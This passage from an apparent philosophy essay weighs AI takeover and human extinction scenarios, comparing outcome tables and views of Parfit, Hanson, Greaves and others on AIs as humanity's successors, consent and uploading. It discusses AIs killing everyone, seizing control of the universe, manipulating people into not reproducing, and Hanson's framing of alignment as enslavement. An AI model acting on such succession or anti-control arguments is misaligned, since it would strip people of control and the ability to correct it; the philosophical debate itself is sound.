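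| Outcome | Harm to people alive at the time | What is missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: everyone lives well without control | None, apart from the loss of control itself | Human control over nearly all the universe |
| B: nine in ten die and the rest regain control | 7.2 billion early deaths | Little, if the survivors rebuild |
| AIs kill everyone but live good lives themselves | Eight billion early deaths | Human beings and their ways of life |
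| AIs kill everyone and feel nothing | Eight billion early deaths | Perhaps everything of value from Earth |
| Everyone freely chooses to have no children | Perhaps loneliness and poor care for the last generation | All later people |

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two disasters, one that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two disasters was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller disaster, because only the larger one prevents all future generations. By that reasoning, B is closer to peace than to extinction. If badness rises in proportion to deaths, as in an example Torres gives, B is nine-tenths as bad as killing everyone.

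Humanity doesn't go extinct in A, but A still involves some of the losses people associate with extinction. Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, fears the end of singing, friendship and jokes, all of which would continue in A. Someone who regrets that humanity might never complete a scientific theory of the universe could even welcome AIs that finished it. But for someone who mourns the vast number of people who would never live, A is almost as bad as extinction, unless the AIs create good lives of some other kind.

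### Are AIs humanity's children?

Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, an AI that killed every human being would itself count as humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct. Two people could therefore agree that human extinction must never happen while one of them worked to replace *Homo sapiens*. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successor. The same article quotes Ord's view that preserving humanity for ever as it is now "may also squander our legacy". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* reports Ord as saying that his definitions aren't meant to leave out animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*.

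Arnold reports Hanson's objection to a lasting authority from memory, and admits that Hanson's view confuses him. Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he writes that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and thinks most of this has been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, love, art, law and liberty, which he expects AIs to pass on when they build new AIs. He concludes that people who fight AIs for being strange are fighting their own descendants.

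Hanson compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth. Space is much bigger, so people living there would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. He thinks it would be a mistake to turn against one kind of descendant before any exist.

Arnold is right that Hanson objects to extreme control, since Hanson describes total alignment as permanent enslavement or mind control. But Hanson doesn't argue in the essay that a future without feelings would be fine, because he expects AIs to inherit awe and friendship. He also sees no reason to expect that AIs will soon be able to kill everyone or want to. Elsewhere he has suggested that in a mild AI revolution, AIs might take only ownership of themselves, and people could live well on their other property.

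Robin Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) attributes the fear partly to prejudice against artificial minds and partly to fear of change. Hanson opposes strict control over descendants, but *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* quotes him as admitting that it "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

His argument is mainly about extinction. A parent can love a strange child and still object if the child plans to kill her. A critic of Hanson's comment remarked that descendants don't usually exterminate their living ancestors. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson responds by asking how sure people are that human descendants wouldn't do so if culture changed much faster. Doubt about that is a reason to worry about human descendants as well as AIs.

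Natural selection is also a poor guide to what people should want. It favours having more children, but many people use contraception and don't think they are making a mistake. A reader of Hanson's blog asked how people would feel if everyone in the future descended from a single family with a different ethnicity and culture. Most people would not feel that their own line had continued, and they might feel the same about AIs trained by a few companies.

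Hanson's own model of competing star colonists raises another problem for his view. If AIs faced similar competition, they could lose the traits that lead him to call them humanity's children.

His warning about control deserves more weight. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* notes that in Yudkowsky's account, both people and AIs want control over the universe, and it recommends taking wariness of such ambitions seriously. People could instead demand only that AIs leave them alive and secure, without dictating what AIs become. This would address the harm of extinction, but it would not prevent what Arnold fears might happen everywhere else.

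### Successors that feel nothing

Arnold fears a universe full of competitors that don't experience or value anything. A calculator multiplies without feeling anything, and he guesses that the chess computer Deep Blue was hardly more self-aware than a thermostat. Competition would preserve strategic thought, because an AI needs it to beat other AIs. But he sees no strong reason to think conscious feeling is the best way to plan. Even an AI with a self-aware core might leave most of its work to unconscious programs.

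He can also imagine thousands of short-lived AIs that each experience the universe in their own way, and he thinks nobody knows with confidence which outcome is more likely.

A commenter on his post was much more optimistic, expecting expansionist AI to appear early, while AIs still had moral worth. Greaves thinks that the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new beings were as intelligent and sentient as humans. She adds that even AIs that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

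Even if the AIs had experiences, those experiences could be bad. Hanson expects AIs to multiply so easily that their wages stay close to what it takes to keep them running. An AI might enjoy such a life, or it might be miserable and unable to stop working. If a tenth of the AIs' resources supported lives as good as those people could have created, and the rest supported nothing of value, *v* would be 0.1. In that case, anyone who thought the survivors in B had a better than 10 percent chance of using the universe well would still prefer B on total welfare.

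### What consent changes

The philosopher Jan Narveson sees nothing bad in people freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity ends as a result. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks nobody could reasonably reject a rule that allowed extinction, as long as the extinction didn't harm the interests of anyone alive against their will. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had no objection to celibacy, but he thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On his view, the loss that follows extinction would remain even if consent removed the harm of going extinct.

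Extinction may harm the living even if nobody is killed. David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, and that the only acceptable way is for people to stop having children. He recognises that the last generation might be miserable, and suggests that having some children could be justified so that the population shrinks in stages.

In a world that AIs dominate, people might agree to changes such as uploading because they have no good alternative. Suppose food and land for a biological person cost $79 a day, while running an uploaded mind costs $1. Someone earning $20 a day must upload or starve, so we can infer little about what they want from their choice. A couple who have no children because they can't afford a bigger home face a milder version of this. A fairer test is what people would choose if they had enough money for either option.

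AIs could also change what people want. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone it is wrong to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres thinks this would presumably be unobjectionable on equivalence views if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. But people might be unable to tell a good argument from manipulation by something far cleverer than they are.

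Some people already look forward to leaving their bodies by uploading their minds. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which, according to one guest, the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. This assumes that an upload is the same person rather than a copy. If it is only a copy, people who agree to an upload procedure that destroys the brain will unknowingly be agreeing to die.

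These enthusiasts also can't consent for everyone else. If nine in ten people uploaded, the rest might lose their schools, hospitals and neighbours and feel forced to follow. Someone who merges with machines in small steps may welcome each step without ever having agreed to the final result. Being able to stop partway or go back would help.

Giving up control has the same problem on a larger scale. A majority could vote to let AIs run the world and be happy with the result, but people born a century later would have to live with that decision. They could give real consent only if the AIs would hand control back when asked.
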